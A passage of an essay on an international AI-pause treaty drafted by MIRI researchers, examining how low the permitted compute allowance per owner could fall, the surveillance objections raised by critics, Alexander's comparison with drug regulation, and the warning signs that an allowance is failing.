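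Later cuts also affect people who bought their hardware lawfully, perhaps after checking that it was under the limit. They could not comply by splitting it up, because the draft forbids breaking up clusters to avoid monitoring. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy the chips, or let owners keep them in a monitored facility and offer benefits such as subsidized electricity.

The cost of compensation looks manageable. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices, and buying a million RTX 5090s at their original list price would cost about $2 billion. Owners' cooperation may be harder to get, and both compensation and compulsory reporting depend on it. Owners who expect the limit to keep falling have a reason not to report their hardware, so each cut could make the next one harder to enforce.

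A lower allowance would also weaken public consent. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help because governments would adopt such an agreement only if many people were worried about AI. They suggest that leaders present reporting hidden chips as "a patriotic or humanitarian duty". That is a reasonable request when the chips are in a secret data center. With an allowance of one H100, governments would be asking people to inform on neighbors who own too many gaming PCs, and an elected government probably couldn't sustain that for long.

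### Where MIRI would stop

Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would be morally undesirable even if it worked. With present hardware, this implies that they would stop lowering the allowance somewhere above one H100-equivalent.

Nothing in the treaty text enforces this. It sets no lower limit on the size of covered clusters that the Director-General or the technical body can choose. The drafters could add a floor of, say, two H100-equivalents that only a formal amendment could change. The floor would restrain officials more than governments, because the Executive Council can amend the treaty by consensus without a vote of the other members.

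This stopping point is in some tension with the drafters' other beliefs, since someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might consider home inspections a minor burden if they helped prevent it. The drafters would rather restrict research to slow the improvement in methods, so that the allowance never has to fall so far. If that also failed, they would have no good option left. They acknowledge that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project succeeds against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

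### The surveillance objection

Critics of Plan A are most persuasive about where the rules could lead. One reader of Alexander's essay on chip regulation would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the limit was "not some fixed benchmark that tech advancement will eventually outpace". A falling limit would be worse for this reader than a fixed one, because it would move closer to the power of home computers even if they never got faster.

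Another reader argued that the comparison with nuclear arms control fails here because enriching uranium is an industrial process with no household use, while AI chips are "somewhat optimized versions of things billions of consumers already own". A third described how the rules could come to cover more chips. Chipmakers would design the most powerful chip that fell just outside the definition, and it would become the cheapest way to train AI. Officials would then extend the definition much further than needed, so that chipmakers couldn't get around it again. This reader saw no incentive for officials to do less.

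A defender of the rules pointed out that laws often draw arbitrary lines. American regulators object to apple butter with four rodent hairs per 100 grams but not three, and enforcing that limit doesn't require a police state. The critic replied that buyers don't pay more for apple butter with more hair in it, whereas chipmakers can earn a great deal by selling chips as close to a limit as possible. Nvidia's slightly slower gaming cards for China support the critic's point. The MIRI draft's limit on whole clusters is harder to avoid this way, but if it fell to one H100-equivalent, the result for owners would be much the same.

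These critics fear a future in which people at home would be "only left enough crumbs to connect to the cloud with" and would depend on companies and governments for any serious computing. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their plan, including centralized chips and the tracking of researchers. They reply that the present course is more dangerous, because an aligned superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made.

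In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander separates a rule's direct harm from the harm done by enforcing it. He says banning cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and drug cartels. He thinks Plan A's rules would be more like those for controlled medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register with the government, submit to inspections and prove their premises are secure, and pharmacies enter each sale in a database that doctors can consult. Doctors and patients put up with paperwork and occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax costs $14 and most people hardly notice the system.

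He argues that chip factories should be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulations are. He adds that the Trump administration introduced identity checks on chip buyers in January 2026, and that he doesn't remember hearing about them at the time.

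Some readers reject the comparison because they dislike the existing rules too. One called the war on drugs and financial surveillance two of the worst regulatory developments of the past 50 years. Saying that chip rules would be no worse is a weak defense to someone who holds this view.

For data-center chips, though, Alexander's reply is convincing, because inspectors don't need to enter anyone's home. It would be much weaker for an allowance of one H100-equivalent. Shops would then have to record ordinary customers, much as pharmacies record patients. More intrusively, because graphics cards last for years while medicines are used up within weeks, officials would also need to know who still had a card and what else was in the building. Searching homes for hardware that people already own, which Alexander isn't defending, is much closer to his cocaine example.

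### How long each line would have to last

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and they expect it may need to last for decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might want to see years of success in solving alignment problems, expert consensus that the methods work, and strong protection against misuse.

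Plan A needs its controls for a much shorter time. It expects governments to take the idea seriously only in 2028 or 2029, and it imagines people handing control to trusted AI systems in about 2040. For roughly the first half of that period, companies would keep training better models under a rising ceiling, so home computers would have to catch up with models that were still improving. One of Alexander's readers argued that consumer hardware matters only "if lab models hit a plateau". Plan A would create such a plateau around 2035 and keep it for about five years, whereas the MIRI draft would create one on the first day.

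The AI Futures Project also describes Plan S, a nearly complete pause with no set end. The plan assumes that AI research would become as taboo as human cloning and that progress would be at least ten times slower. At a tenth of the threefold rate, or about 12% a year, the safe limit would fall from 16 H100s to 5.3 after ten years, 1.8 after 20 and 0.6 after 30. A ten-year agreement would never need to cover ordinary households, but a pause of several decades would have to cover them in its third decade, or sooner as gaming cards improved.

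A reviewer of the scenario doubts that governments could slow progress this much without "fairly massive and intrusive AI-assisted surveillance". If the reviewer is right, a research ban would spare gaming PC owners largely by putting researchers under surveillance.

### Signs that an allowance is failing

Some of the warning signs would come from the technical body's own tests, and others from shops, inspectors and the Executive Council:

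- Small models match banned ones. If a new model trained with 10^23 FLOP does as well as one that took 10^24 when the agreement began, 16 H100s can do in 73 days what used to take them two years.
- Old models improve sharply without further training, because people have found better ways to use them.
- A top gaming card passes one H100-equivalent, the level above which governments monitor sales.
- People train useful models across many home computers without any data-center chips.
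- Inspectors keep finding clusters that nobody declared, especially if they find them by accident.
- The Director-General makes urgent cuts and the council lets them lapse.

Lowering the allowance is the right response to only some of these problems, such as small models catching up with banned ones. When gaming cards pass one H100-equivalent, governments should instead raise the threshold for monitoring sales, because the old one would hide suspicious purchases among thousands of innocent ones. And if inspectors can't find the clusters that are already over the limit, lowering it would only add to the number they have to find.
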